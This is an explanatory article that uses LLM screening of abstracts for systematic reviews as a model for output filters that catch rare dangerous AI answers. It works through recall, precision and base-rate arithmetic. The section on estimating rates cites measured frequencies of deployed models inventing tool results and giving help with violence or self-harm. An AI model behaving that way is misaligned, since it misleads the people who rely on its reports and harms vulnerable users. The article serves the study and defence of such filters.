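# High-recall, low-precision screening as a model for filtering rare dangerous AI outputs

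## Two screening tasks and the measures they share

A systematic review gathers every study that bears on one research question and weighs them together. To avoid missing any, reviewers search broadly and then screen the hundreds or thousands of records they find, most of which are irrelevant. Researchers have tested large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as screeners. Some configurations have high recall and low precision, meaning they keep nearly every relevant paper but also let through many irrelevant ones.

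Companies that run AI systems also have a sorting problem. Nearly everything a chatbot writes is harmless, but it might occasionally write something dangerous, such as workable help with a biological weapon. To catch such cases, the companies use output filters, which are classifiers that read what the AI system produces and flag dangerous content. As in review screening, the target is rare and a miss is worse than a false alarm. The question is whether the review screeners' approach of catching almost everything and tolerating many false alarms is a usable model for an output filter.

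### Sorting abstracts for a review

Each item in this task is a record, the title and abstract of one paper. The reviewers fix eligibility criteria in advance, and a positive is a record that meets them. In the usual practice, as described in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2025), two or more researchers who know the field mark each record for inclusion or exclusion, at no more than about two abstracts a minute. Sanghera and colleagues re-ran the search behind a review on acute stroke care and got 20,319 records, seven of which belonged in the review. At two abstracts a minute, one person would need about 170 hours to screen them all.

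A flag here means "keep this one", and reviewers then fetch the full paper and read it. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review*, a standard from an organisation that publishes systematic reviews in health care, requires at least two people to judge each study independently, on the full text where possible. Because this closer reading comes later, the first pass can keep papers whose relevance is uncertain. Cochrane's training slides (2022) advise reviewers to remove what is obviously irrelevant but otherwise to "be inclusive".

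Human screeners follow this advice, and as a result their first pass is often imprecise even without language models. Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025), in *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, tested models on three finished reviews. In the largest, on antibiotic-resistant bacteria, people had kept 322 of 21,116 records after reading titles and abstracts. Only 25 of those 322, fewer than one in twelve, remained after the full-text reading.

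"Relevant" can mean either the 322 records that looked eligible from the abstract or the 25 that were actually eligible. Either list can serve as the reference standard, the judgement taken as the truth when counting a classifier's errors, and a screener can score differently on each. Sciurti and colleagues reported results against both.

A miss is an eligible record that the screener excludes. Sanghera and colleagues call this the more damaging error, because the excluded study plays no part in the evidence synthesis. If the screener keeps an ineligible record, someone has to spend time reading the paper. Losing an eligible study may matter little if ten other trials found the same result, or it may skew the conclusion that doctors later rely on, and the reviewers usually won't know which has happened.

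### Checking what an AI system produces

An output filter screens an AI system's answers, usually together with the conversation that led to them. The filter that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built at the AI company Anthropic reads both (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026).

Here company policy defines what counts as a positive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for a system that browses the web and runs code for users, sorts biological content into classes. Help with weapons work that is unlikely to have any legitimate use is dangerous. Practical help with designing, modifying or spreading a self-replicating biological agent is also dangerous, even though a vaccine developer might need such help. General scientific explanation is fine. An honest vaccine researcher can therefore trigger a flag that is correct under the policy and get no answer, a situation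 with no real counterpart in abstract screening.

The boundary of "harmless" also varies. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on the safeguards of one of Anthropic's Claude models, explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this band the safety margin. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) counted blocked requests inside the margin as false positives. A month later, writing about the successor model Fable 5.1, Anthropic described false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Read strictly, that definition excludes benign requests that the classifier is meant to block. Either definition works for the arithmetic below, as long as it is used consistently.

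Software acts on the flag first. OpenAI's filter determines whether the user may see the answer, while Anthropic sends the request to a less capable model. A wrong flag therefore affects a user in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI's human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, later look for users to ban. In a literature review, the people who decide how generous to be also do the extra reading, whereas the company running a filter makes that decision and its users bear much of the burden.

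When the filter misses, a dangerous answer reaches whoever asked for it. Anthropic says it accepts many false alarms in biology because misuse there could be catastrophic. One miss need not lead to disaster, because in OpenAI's threat model an attacker probes the system for weeks or months before causing harm, which leaves further chances to notice. Even so, the worst case is far worse than losing a trial from a review. OpenAI says it optimised for high recall over precision and accepts that it will sometimes block safe uses. Sciurti and colleagues also put sensitivity first for reviews and tolerate imprecision.

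### The two-by-two table

Suppose a review has 1,000 records, of which 20 are relevant. These proportions are fairly ordinary, since the five reviews in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* had 485 to 3,966 records and 20 to 70 eligible studies each. In this invented review, the screener keeps 117 records, 19 of them relevant.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
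|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (kept) | 19 true positives | 98 false positives | 117 |
| Not flagged (excluded) | 1 false negative | 882 true negatives | 883 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

For an output filter, the column headings become "dangerous" and "harmless". All the basic measures are ratios of numbers in this table.

| Measure | What it is | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (prevalence) | Relevant share of all items | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |
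| Recall (sensitivity) | Flagged share of relevant items | 19 / 20 | 95% |
| False positive rate | Flagged share of irrelevant items | 98 / 980 | 10% |
| Specificity | Unflagged share of irrelevant items | 882 / 980 | 90% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | Relevant share of flagged items | 19 / 117 | 16.2% |
| Flag rate | Flagged share of all items | 117 / 1,000 | 11.7% |
| Workload saved | Excluded share of all items | 883 / 1,000 | 88.3% |

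Readers most often confuse the denominators. A false positive rate of 10% means that 10% of the 980 irrelevant records are flagged, not that 10% of flags are wrong. Five flags in six are wrong in this example, because irrelevant records vastly outnumber relevant ones. Workload saved is also easy to misread. Sanghera and colleagues, like Sciurti and colleagues, count only the correctly excluded records, which would give 88.2% in the example.

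An operator can work out the flag rate without a reference standard, by counting flags. Workload saved, as the table defines it, is one minus the flag rate. Cunningham and colleagues ran their filter on Anthropic's production traffic and found a flag rate of 0.05%, or five in every 10,000 exchanges. Since false alarms are a subset of all flags, the false positive rate can be at most about 0.05% too. An operator can't work out recall from the flag rate, because a count of flags leaves out the dangerous exchanges that the filter missed.

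The table omits plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, because a worse screener can score higher on it. The invented screener gets 901 of 1,000 records right, or 90.1%. A screener that excluded every record would get 980 right, or 98%, but would find none of the 20 relevant records.

### From base rate to precision

Precision is what a person handling flags experiences, and it depends on how common positives are. The flags come from two sources. Relevant items contribute recall × base rate, and irrelevant items contribute false positive rate × (1 − base rate). Together they make up the flag rate, and precision is the first source's share of it:

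precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given evidence. With the example's figures, it gives 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.098), or 16.2% again.

Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, show how changing only the base rate affects the share of positive results that are correct. Their example is a liver scan with a sensitivity of 0.895 and a specificity of 0.628. In the original study, three quarters of the patients had abnormal livers, and 88% of the positive scans were correct. If only a quarter of the patients had abnormal livers, 45% of the positive scans would be correct.

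Dangerous outputs are likely to be far rarer than liver disease among patients sent for a scan. Suppose, for illustration, that one output in 10,000 is dangerous and a filter has the same recall and false positive rate as the invented screener. Out of a million outputs, the filter catches 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and also flags 99,990 harmless ones. Its precision is just under 0.1%, or one correct flag in about 1,050, even though it is no worse at telling the two kinds of item apart than the screener was on the abstracts.

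The same calculation is easier to follow in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not. In the review the odds that a random record is relevant are 20 to 980, or about 0.020. Among flagged records they are 19 to 98, or about 0.194. The flag has multiplied the odds by 9.5, and 9.5 is recall divided by the false positive rate (0.95 / 0.10):

odds after a flag = odds before × (recall / false positive rate)

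Medical statisticians call this multiplier the positive likelihood ratio. Its formula does not include the base rate, which makes it useful for applying a result from one setting to another. Deeks and Altman (2004) recommend it for this reason in *Diagnostic tests 4*, because predictive values can rarely be generalised beyond the study that produced them. In their example, a history of heavy smoking has a ratio of about 20 as a sign of obstructive airway disease, so it raises a patient's probability of having the disease from 10% to about 69%.

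Deeks and Altman also repeat a rule of thumb that a likelihood ratio above 10 is strong evidence in most circumstances. Dangerous outputs are too rare for that rule to apply. If one output in 10,000 is dangerous, a flag from a filter with a ratio of 20 raises the probability of danger to only about 0.2%. For half its flags to be right, the filter would need a ratio of about 10,000. With 95% recall, that would allow only one false alarm in roughly 10,500 harmless outputs. Altman and Bland had written ten years earlier that a high ratio may show that a test is useful without making a positive result a good sign of disease.

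The ratio applies to a new population only if the mix of cases stays the same. Classifiers make most of their mistakes on borderline items, so recall and the false positive rate both shift when borderline items become more or less common. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes a hypothetical doctor who has two reports on the same test for bacterial infection. The first compares infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and gives a sensitivity and specificity of 97%, a ratio of about 32. The second covers a general population and gives a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, a ratio of 9. If one in ten of the doctor's own patients has an infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first report and 50% by the second.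 Similarly, testers who compare blatant weapons requests with small talk will measure a better ratio for a filter than it achieves on traffic full of students' questions about viruses.

### Why recall alone is not enough

A screener can achieve perfect recall by flagging everything. In the invented review, such a screener finds all 20 relevant records, but it has a false positive rate of 100%, a likelihood ratio of 1 and a precision of 2%, which is the base rate. It saves no work. A screener that flags 95% of records at random will reach 95% recall on average, and its flags are just as uninformative. Readers therefore can't judge a screener's usefulness from a reported recall of 95% or even 100% without also knowing its false positive rate or flag rate.

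Real models can come close to this. In the review of antibiotic-resistant bacteria, Sciurti and colleagues found that the small model Llama 3.1 8B had a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of about 12.7%, judged against the records people had kept after screening titles and abstracts. The likelihood ratio is 1.14, so a record that the model kept had a 1.7% chance of being relevant, compared with 1.5% for a record chosen at random. The researchers would still have had to read about seven eighths of the records.

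A "usable" filter misses few dangerous outputs without requiring too much staff time to review flags, using too much computing to run the checks, or denying answers to too many legitimate users. How heavy these burdens are depends on scale and on what follows a flag. The invented screener leaves a review team with 117 papers to read, which takes a few weeks at worst. A filter with the same recall and false positive rate would produce about 100,000 flags on a million outputs. If people spent one minute on each flag, they would need nearly 1,700 hours to find 95 dangerous outputs. If software blocked every flagged output instead, one in ten harmless answers would never reach the user.

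## What language-model screeners achieve in systematic reviews

The hypothetical screener above caught 95% of relevant records and flagged 10% of irrelevant ones. Both rates vary widely among real screeners. When Sanghera and colleagues compared models on the same records, one kept every eligible paper but also kept more than half of the ineligible ones. Another excluded 98% of the ineligible records but missed more than a sixth of the eligible papers.

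### Twenty-three Cochrane reviews

Sanghera and colleagues took all 23 reviews in one 2023 issue of the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews and repeated their database searches, which returned 119,695 records with abstracts. The reviews had included 271 of these records, about one in 440, and the researchers used those inclusion lists as the reference standard. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, Llama 3 70B from Meta and Claude Sonnet 3.5 from Anthropic. Each model received the review's title, its inclusion criteria and one abstract at a time, and answered "include" or "exclude". All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but the study is still useful because it clearly separates the causes of those scores.

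The researchers could not set a threshold because the models gave no numerical score, so they varied the wording of the prompt instead. One version described the task neutrally. Four others encouraged inclusion increasingly strongly, and the researchers called them "mild", "moderate", "heavy" and "extreme". They also counted a model's repeated failure to give a readable answer as "include".

To compare the prompts cheaply, they built a development set of 800 records, containing the 271 eligible papers and 23 excluded records from each review. Prompts that favoured inclusion more strongly tended to have higher recall and lower precision, but the effect of the same wording varied widely between models. With the "heavy" prompt, recall was 1.000 for GPT-3.5 and only 0.760 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. With the "extreme" prompt, it was 0.911 for GPT-4o and 0.605 for GPT-4 Turbo.

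For the full set of records, the researchers dropped GPT-4 Turbo. For most of the other models, they used whichever prompt had produced the best average of recall and specificity, but they kept the "heavy" prompt for GPT-3.5 because it had missed nothing with that prompt. The missed papers, flagged records and likelihood ratios below are calculated from the published rates.

| Model and prompt | Recall | Papers missed, of 271 | False positive rate | Records flagged | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
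|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, "heavy" | 1.000 | 0 | 58.1% | about 69,700 | 0.4% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o, "extreme" | 0.904 | 26 | 5.1% | about 6,400 | 3.8% | 18 |
| Llama 3, neutral | 0.841 | 43 | 22.4% | about 27,000 | 0.8% | 3.8 |
| Sonnet 3.5, neutral | 0.823 | 48 | 1.8% | about 2,300 | 9.6% | 46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, "heavy" | 0.756 | 66 | 2.4% | about 3,000 | 6.8% | 32 |

GPT-3.5 with the same prompt had a precision of 0.458 on the development set but 0.004 on the full set, more than a hundred times lower, even though its false positive rate fell slightly, from 61% to 58%. Precision fell because the full set had 119,424 ineligible records for the 271 eligible papers, while the development set had 529.

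A flag from the GPT-3.5 screener, which had perfect recall, raised the probability that a record was eligible only from 0.23% to 0.39%, whereas a flag from Sonnet 3.5 raised it to nearly 10%. The GPT-3.5 screener was still useful to reviewers because it excluded about 50,000 records without losing an eligible paper. At two abstracts a minute, reading those records would take one person more than 400 hours. But an output filter with the same false positive rate would flag 58% of all harmless answers. Even Sonnet 3.5's false positive rate of 1.8% is far above the 0.05% flag rate that Anthropic measured for its own filter on production traffic.

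The perfect recall should also be discounted somewhat, because the 271 eligible papers in the full set are the ones the researchers had used to choose the prompts. The large run therefore added new records for testing false alarms but no new eligible papers for testing recall. This benefits GPT-3.5 most, because they chose its prompt for missing none of the 271. They had also drafted the first prompts on GPT-3.5, which they acknowledge may have favoured it.

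### Combining two screeners

Sanghera and colleagues also simulated pairs of screeners. A parallel combination keeps a record if either screener includes it, while a series combination keeps it only if both do. Adding a screener in parallel can therefore never lower recall or the number of false alarms, and adding one in series can never raise either.

On the development set, 66 parallel pairs reached perfect recall. Six paired a model with a human researcher, and the other 60 paired two models or two prompts. On the full set, where the researchers could test only pairs of models, four parallel pairs reached perfect recall. All four included GPT-3.5 with the "heavy" prompt, which had perfect recall on its own. The best of the four, GPT-3.5 with Sonnet 3.5, saved 41.8% of the workload. GPT-3.5 would have saved almost the same amount alone, so the best figure for combinations at perfect recall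 mainly reflects the performance of one permissive model.

GPT-4o missed 26 eligible papers and Sonnet 3.5 missed 48. If their errors had been independent, only four or five papers would have been missed by both, and the pair's recall would have been 0.983. In fact both missed 17, which put the pair's recall at 0.937. The overlap may arise because some abstracts leave out facts needed to apply the criteria. Adding Sonnet still improved on GPT-4o's recall, and the pair flagged 5.5% of the ineligible records, only slightly more than GPT-4o did alone.

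Running two models in series, so that both had to accept a paper, raised precision but lost eligible papers. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Sonnet 3.5 together correctly excluded 99.1% of all records, the highest workload saving in the study, but their recall was 0.69, so they missed 84 eligible papers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o together had a recall of 0.904, the same as GPT-4o alone. Placing a permissive stage before a stricter one can at best match the stricter stage's recall.

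### Other tests of older models

GPT-3.5 showed the same high recall and weak discrimination in another study. *Sensitivity, specificity and avoidable workload of using a large language models* (Tran, Gartlehner and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 22,666 records from five reviews published after the model's training data ended. The program checked each record's study design, population, intervention, comparison and outcomes with separate questions, and stopped at the first one the record failed. Pooled recall was 97.1% and specificity 37.7%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.6.

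Results varied widely between the pooled reviews. Measured against the original reviewers' decisions, recall was 81.3% in a review of COVID-19 treatments for outpatients, and the screener flagged 43% of the irrelevant records. In a review on dairy intake, recall was 99.2%, but the screener flagged 91% of the irrelevant records, giving a likelihood ratio of only 1.09.

*GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo in Title and Abstract Screening* (Oami, Okada and Nakada, 2025) compared the two models on the same prompt. The study used 16,669 records from five clinical questions behind a Japanese sepsis guideline, of which the guideline's reviewers had included 41. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a recall of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.51, while GPT-4 Turbo had 0.85 and 0.98. The recall estimates are imprecise because so few papers were eligible, and the interval for GPT-4 Turbo runs from 0.63 to 0.95. The difference in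 false alarms is too large to be chance. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 2% of the ineligible records and GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 49%, so the likelihood ratio rose from under 2 to about 42 with the newer model. Both models missed roughly one eligible paper in six, even though earlier work had refined the prompt to increase its sensitivity.

These screeners answered yes or no, whereas Sciurti and colleagues asked three compact models, small enough to be cheap or to run on a local computer, to rate each record from 0 to 100. They applied cut-offs of 25, 50 and 75, which shows how the threshold affects the results. In their review of vitamin supplements for COVID-19, recall was between 87.5% and 93.1% at the two lower cut-offs. At 75, it ranged from 73.6% to 91.7%, while specificity rose above 90% for every model. Across the three reviews, precision stayed below 10% at a cut-off of 25 and never exceeded 26%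 at 75, measured against the records people had kept after reading titles and abstracts.

A rating scale helps only if the model's ratings are spread across it. In the review of antibiotic-resistant bacteria, Llama 3.1 8B kept almost everything at all three cut-offs because so few of its ratings fell between them. The best threshold for that model on that review was 97, so an operator who set 75, believing it was strict, would have screened less strictly than intended.

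The strongest result in the study came from a majority vote of the three models, a compromise between combining them in parallel and in series. Sciurti and colleagues judged it against the papers that had survived full-text reading, which numbered 18, 25 and 37 in the three reviews. At a cut-off of 75, the vote found all 80, with specificities between 86.5% and 96.1% across the reviews. Eighty papers are a small basis for claiming perfect recall, but the result shows that very high recall need not bring as many false alarms as GPT-3.5 produced. Precision remained poor, at no more than 11% for any configuration against that reference standard.

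### Newer models

Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, prioritized recall over precision. They revised their prompts on five sample papers per review, aiming for 100% recall. The final version told the model to reject a record only if the abstract plainly contradicted a criterion, and to assume that missing information might be in the full paper. Recall ranged from 90.5% to 100% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 90% to 100% for Llama 3.1. Qwen 2.5 had lower recall under the same instructions, from 76.7% to 88.9%, but excluded more irrelevant records.

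The false positive rate and precision of Gemini 2.0 Flash can be calculated from the number of papers that went on to full-text reading. Any range for precision in the table reflects the range of recall.

| Subject of review | Records | Eligible | Base rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh to prevent hernias | 3,937 | 18 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 15% |
| Antivirals after kidney transplant | 3,055 | 21 | 0.7% | 9.7% | 6–7% |
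| High- or moderate-intensity statins | 2,890 | 30 | 1.0% | 3.7% | 21–22% |
| Prevention of osteoporotic fractures | 572 | 44 | 7.7% | 16.5% | 31–34% |
| Cost-utility of heart failure drugs | 365 | 68 | 18.6% | 19.9% | 51–54% |

Precision was highest in the heart failure review, even though the model's false positive rate was also highest there, because nearly a fifth of the records were eligible. In the three reviews with a base rate of about 1% or less, false positive rates were much lower, but roughly 80% to more than 90% of the flagged records were ineligible.

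*Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews* (Shin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested models newer than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which dates from early 2025, on a small review of antibiotics in joint replacement. Human reviewers had kept 26 of its 165 records. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5 had a recall of 90.4% and a specificity of 80.6%. GPT-5 Pro, the more powerful version, had a recall of only 57.7% and a specificity of 99%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 46.1% and a specificity of 96.1%. A team choosing by overall accuracy would have picked GPT-5 Pro and lost eleven of the 26 papers. GPT-5 also kept 62 records in its first run but only 39 in its second, three weeks later, with the same prompt.

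Just under half of GPT-5's flags were correct in a review where about one record in six was relevant. If the same likelihood ratio of about 4.7 held at the base rate of the 23 Cochrane reviews, precision would be about 1%.

By contrast, *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026), the largest test of 2026 models, found low recall. It tested eight models, each its developer's best-ranked on a public leaderboard, on 1,726 records from 24 software engineering reviews. It used the same prompt as the team's earlier benchmark to allow comparison with seven older models. Recall for the new models ranged from 0.33 to 0.48 and precision from 0.57 to 0.75. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest precision, at 0.75, and found 38% of the relevant papers. GPT-5.5 found 41%. On average, the new models missed 59% of the relevant papers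 and the older ones 49%. GPT-4o, from 2024, missed 128 relevant papers, while Opus 4.7 missed 221.

This is the reverse of the high-recall profile, even though these models are far more capable than GPT-3.5. The two generations scored about the same on a measure that combines true and false positives and negatives, so the newer models do not necessarily understand abstracts less well. They included records less readily. High precision was also easier to achieve here than in a typical medical review because 21% of the records were relevant.

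The share of relevant papers that models miss depends partly on the review. On the full benchmark of 34,528 records, it ranged from 18% in one review to 85% in another, a wider spread than between any two models. Some criteria depend on facts that abstracts rarely include, such as where the paper appeared. Having many criteria also leads models to miss more papers. When Huotala and colleagues had software derive the overall decision from the model's verdict on each criterion, each model missed about ten more relevant papers on average. Under this method, a record must pass every criterion, so one mistaken verdict is enough to exclude it.

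Careful tuning can recover much of the recall. Huotala and colleagues describe work by Qiu and others, published in 2026, in which a model tuned in steps reached 100% recall with a specificity between 85.6% and 93%. This is about the best result in the recent evidence. It corresponds to a likelihood ratio between 7 and 14, so if one record in 440 is eligible, the screener's precision would be 2% to 3%. Precision therefore stays low when relevant papers are rare and researchers demand high recall.

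Some developers now use a pipeline of model calls for the whole review. *meta-pipe* (2026) automates reviews from search to meta-analysis, but its developers were still validating it against Cochrane reviews when they described it and had no results to report yet.

### How people compare

Most of these studies treat human reviewers' decisions as correct, which gives those reviewers perfect recall by definition. Independent tests show lower recall. Sanghera and colleagues cite 87% for a trained person screening alone and 97% when two people screen every abstract. *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* (Aigner, Ganzinger and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar recall for a single reviewer, 86%, with a specificity of 79%. In that study, Llama 3.1 8B matched the single reviewer's recall on average across six reviews but raised more false alarms.

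Screeners from outside a review team may do worse. Three researchers who screened the 800-record development set for Sanghera and colleagues each found between 72.0% and 77.5% of the eligible papers and flagged about 4% of the ineligible ones. Sonnet 3.5 found more of the eligible papers than any of them and flagged slightly fewer ineligible ones. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) found that people and GPT-5.4 each recovered 82% to 83% of the known eligible records.

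Human errors also distort the models' scores. Tran and colleagues rechecked every record on which GPT-3.5 and the original reviewers had disagreed. They found 97 papers that the reviewers had wrongly excluded and the model had kept, which had first counted as false alarms. The model had wrongly excluded 187 papers that the reviewers had kept, so it was still less reliable than the reviewers, but the gap was smaller than in the raw comparison.

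A second person seems to help more than a second model. If two people each find 87% of the relevant papers and their errors are unrelated, together they would find 98.3%, which is close to the reported 97%. The same calculation gives 98.3% for GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.5, but together they found only 93.7%. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies and different papers, but it gives some reason to pair a model with a person, as Sanghera and colleagues recommend, before pairing it with another model.

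A model with a recall above 90% is therefore within the range of ordinary practice for a review. But someone building an output filter can't use that range to decide how many missed dangerous answers would be tolerable.

### What the prompt decides and what the model decides

In *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026) wrote 515 prompts and ran each on three openly available models and four reviews. Changing the wording could make the models much stricter or more permissive, but no prompt made them good at the task. Averaged over models and reviews, recall ranged from 35.6% to 98.8% depending on the prompt, and specificity ranged from 4.6% to 68.9%. The average of recall and specificity, which is 50% for a screener that guesses, never exceeded 71.6% for any prompt.

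Part of the high recall came from short prompts with little information about the review. Adam and colleagues found that such prompts raised recall, presumably because a model without criteria has few grounds for excluding anything. Including the selection criteria raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about eight points. A prompt can therefore both shift the threshold and supply information that helps the model tell relevant from irrelevant records, but only the information improves the screener.

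A model's settings also affect which studies it selects. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* compared three modes of GPT-5 on one screening task. The Auto mode applied the criteria so rigidly that it excluded every article, while the Agent mode included studies only loosely related to the topic.

The same shift raised the false-positive rate of a more capable model, Sonnet 3.5. With the neutral prompt, it found 82% of the eligible papers in the development set of Sanghera and colleagues and flagged 3.4% of the others. With the "extreme" prompt, it must have found at least 99.6%, since a series combination that included it reached that figure. But the researchers judged the neutral prompt better on the average of recall and specificity, which means the "extreme" version must have flagged more than a fifth of the ineligible records. The likelihood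 ratio of its flags fell from about 24 to below 5. The change of prompt alone moved the model a long way towards the profile of GPT-3.5.

A low base rate also reduces precision, including in tools that predate language-model screeners. *Faster title and abstract screening?* (2015) tested Abstrackr, a program that learns from reviewers' decisions as they screen. Its precision was 29.2% on 1,735 records for a review of heart scans after stroke. Precision fell to 6.8% on a broader set of 15,920 records for the same review, although the program found 181 relevant papers in both sets.

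Prompts and thresholds therefore produce the high recall, and precision is low mostly because positives are rare, so the combination is not inherent to language models. At a given recall, some models raise far more false alarms than others, as the comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo on the same sepsis records showed. Better models improve precision a great deal, but it can still be very low when positives are rare enough. If one output in 10,000 were dangerous, a filter that discriminated as well as GPT-4 Turbo did on those records would be right about once in every 240 flags.

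## Estimating how rare dangerous outputs are

A review team knows how many records it has before screening starts, because the search returns a fixed set. By the end, someone has judged every record, so the team also knows the base rate of eligible papers. In the reviews described above, this rate ranged from about three per ten thousand records, in the stroke review, to several per cent and occasionally more. The overall rate across the 23 Cochrane reviews was 0.23%, or 226 per 100,000, which is a convenient figure for comparison.

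The operator of an AI system has to estimate the base rate of dangerous outputs, since new outputs keep arriving and nobody reads them all. A poor estimate matters a great deal, because when dangerous outputs are rare, the screen's precision falls almost in proportion to the base rate.

### Published rates and what they count

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rates from real traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users and messages show signs of a mental health crisis. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic classified 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The figures closest to what an output filter needs come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026),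 for which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had a model grade ChatGPT's answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table gives their results for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

| Source | What it counts | Unit | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Users active in a week | 150 |
| OpenAI | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent | Messages | 50 |
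| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users active in a week | 70 |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Messages | 10 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | Conversations | 76 |
| Williams and colleagues | Model misstates or invents tool results | Answers | 206.8 |
| Williams and colleagues | Model helps with violent wrongdoing | Answers | 15.9 |
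| Williams and colleagues | Model gives unsafe help involving self-harm | Answers | 3.7 |

The base rate of dangerous outputs depends on how often people ask for something dangerous and how often the model complies. The OpenAI estimates from 2025 describe people in distress, most of whom may have received a good answer. Signs of suicidal thinking appeared in 50 messages per 100,000, while GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help involving self-harm in 3.7 answers per 100,000. An output filter has to detect the second event, which is about 13 times rarer, though this ratio is rough because the figures come from different models and different measurements.

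Answers that helped with violent wrongdoing were about 14 times rarer than eligible papers in the Cochrane comparison, and unsafe answers about self-harm were about 60 times rarer. Invented tool results were nearly as common as eligible papers.

### Why a flag rate is not a base rate

The flag rate of a running filter is an unreliable estimate of the base rate. It includes false alarms and omits misses, so it can be far above the base rate or somewhat below it. The filter that Cunningham and colleagues built flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version, but this difference does not mean that dangerous exchanges had become seven times rarer.

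A filter's flag rate sets a ceiling on how common dangerous outputs are, if its recall is known. The dangerous outputs it catches can't outnumber its flags, so the base rate is at most the flag rate divided by recall. If a filter flags 0.05% of exchanges and catches 95% of the dangerous ones, at most about one exchange in 1,900 is dangerous. If it catches only half, the ceiling is one in 1,000. The true rate could be close to zero in both cases, because almost every flag could be wrong.

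Reading a sample of the flags lets researchers estimate how many are false alarms and subtract them from the count. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of users' abuse of chatbots, combined a word list with a moderation tool and flagged 3.00% of users' turns. Precision was 39.5% for flags from the word list alone and 8.1% for those from the moderation tool alone. Adjusting for precision lowered the estimate to 0.90%. Multiplying a flag rate by precision counts only the cases the detectors caught, so the result underestimates the true rate if they missed any.

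The rates in the table above also depend on automatic classifiers. The self-harm rate is 3.7 per 100,000, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 27,000 would account for the whole figure. Williams and colleagues validated their classifiers but acknowledge that the classifiers may be imperfect. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates substantially. The rates are therefore better evidence of a problem's rough scale than of its exact size.

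### The unit of counting

The record is the natural unit in a review, but an AI company can count answers, conversations, accounts or an agent's complete runs at a task. The same events give a different rate depending on the unit. OpenAI's estimated rate for signs of psychosis or mania was seven times higher per weekly user than per message, because a user who writes many messages counts as positive if one of them shows those signs.

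The gap between the rate per answer and the rate per conversation depends on how dangerous answers cluster. Suppose every conversation has ten answers and one answer in 10,000 is dangerous. If each dangerous answer falls in a different conversation, one conversation in 1,000 contains one. If they come ten to a conversation, only one conversation in 10,000 does. In the study of abuse towards chatbots, 4.96% of users' turns and 6.82% of conversations were flagged by at least one detector. This modest difference could reflect short conversations or clustered flags.

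The choice of unit matters more when attackers are persistent. Someone who tries a thousand times to get weapons advice can add as many as a thousand dangerous outputs to the count, but only one account. The rate per output matters for software that blocks answers, while a team looking for users to ban needs the rate per account. The recall and false positive rate in the precision formula must use the same unit the operator chooses for this rate.

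### Sampling the traffic

The most direct method is to draw outputs at random and judge each one, but this requires a large sample. If a random sample of n outputs contains no dangerous ones, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n (the rule of three). Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 outputs with no dangerous ones, or 500 hours of reading at a minute each. Measuring a rate of one in 10,000 to within about 20% takes roughly 100 dangerous outputs, and so a sample of about a million.

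Williams and colleagues used models to read about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but they could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only at rates above about one in 35,000. That limit assumes that their audit notices any behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. They point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million. The chance of seeing it would be under 10%.

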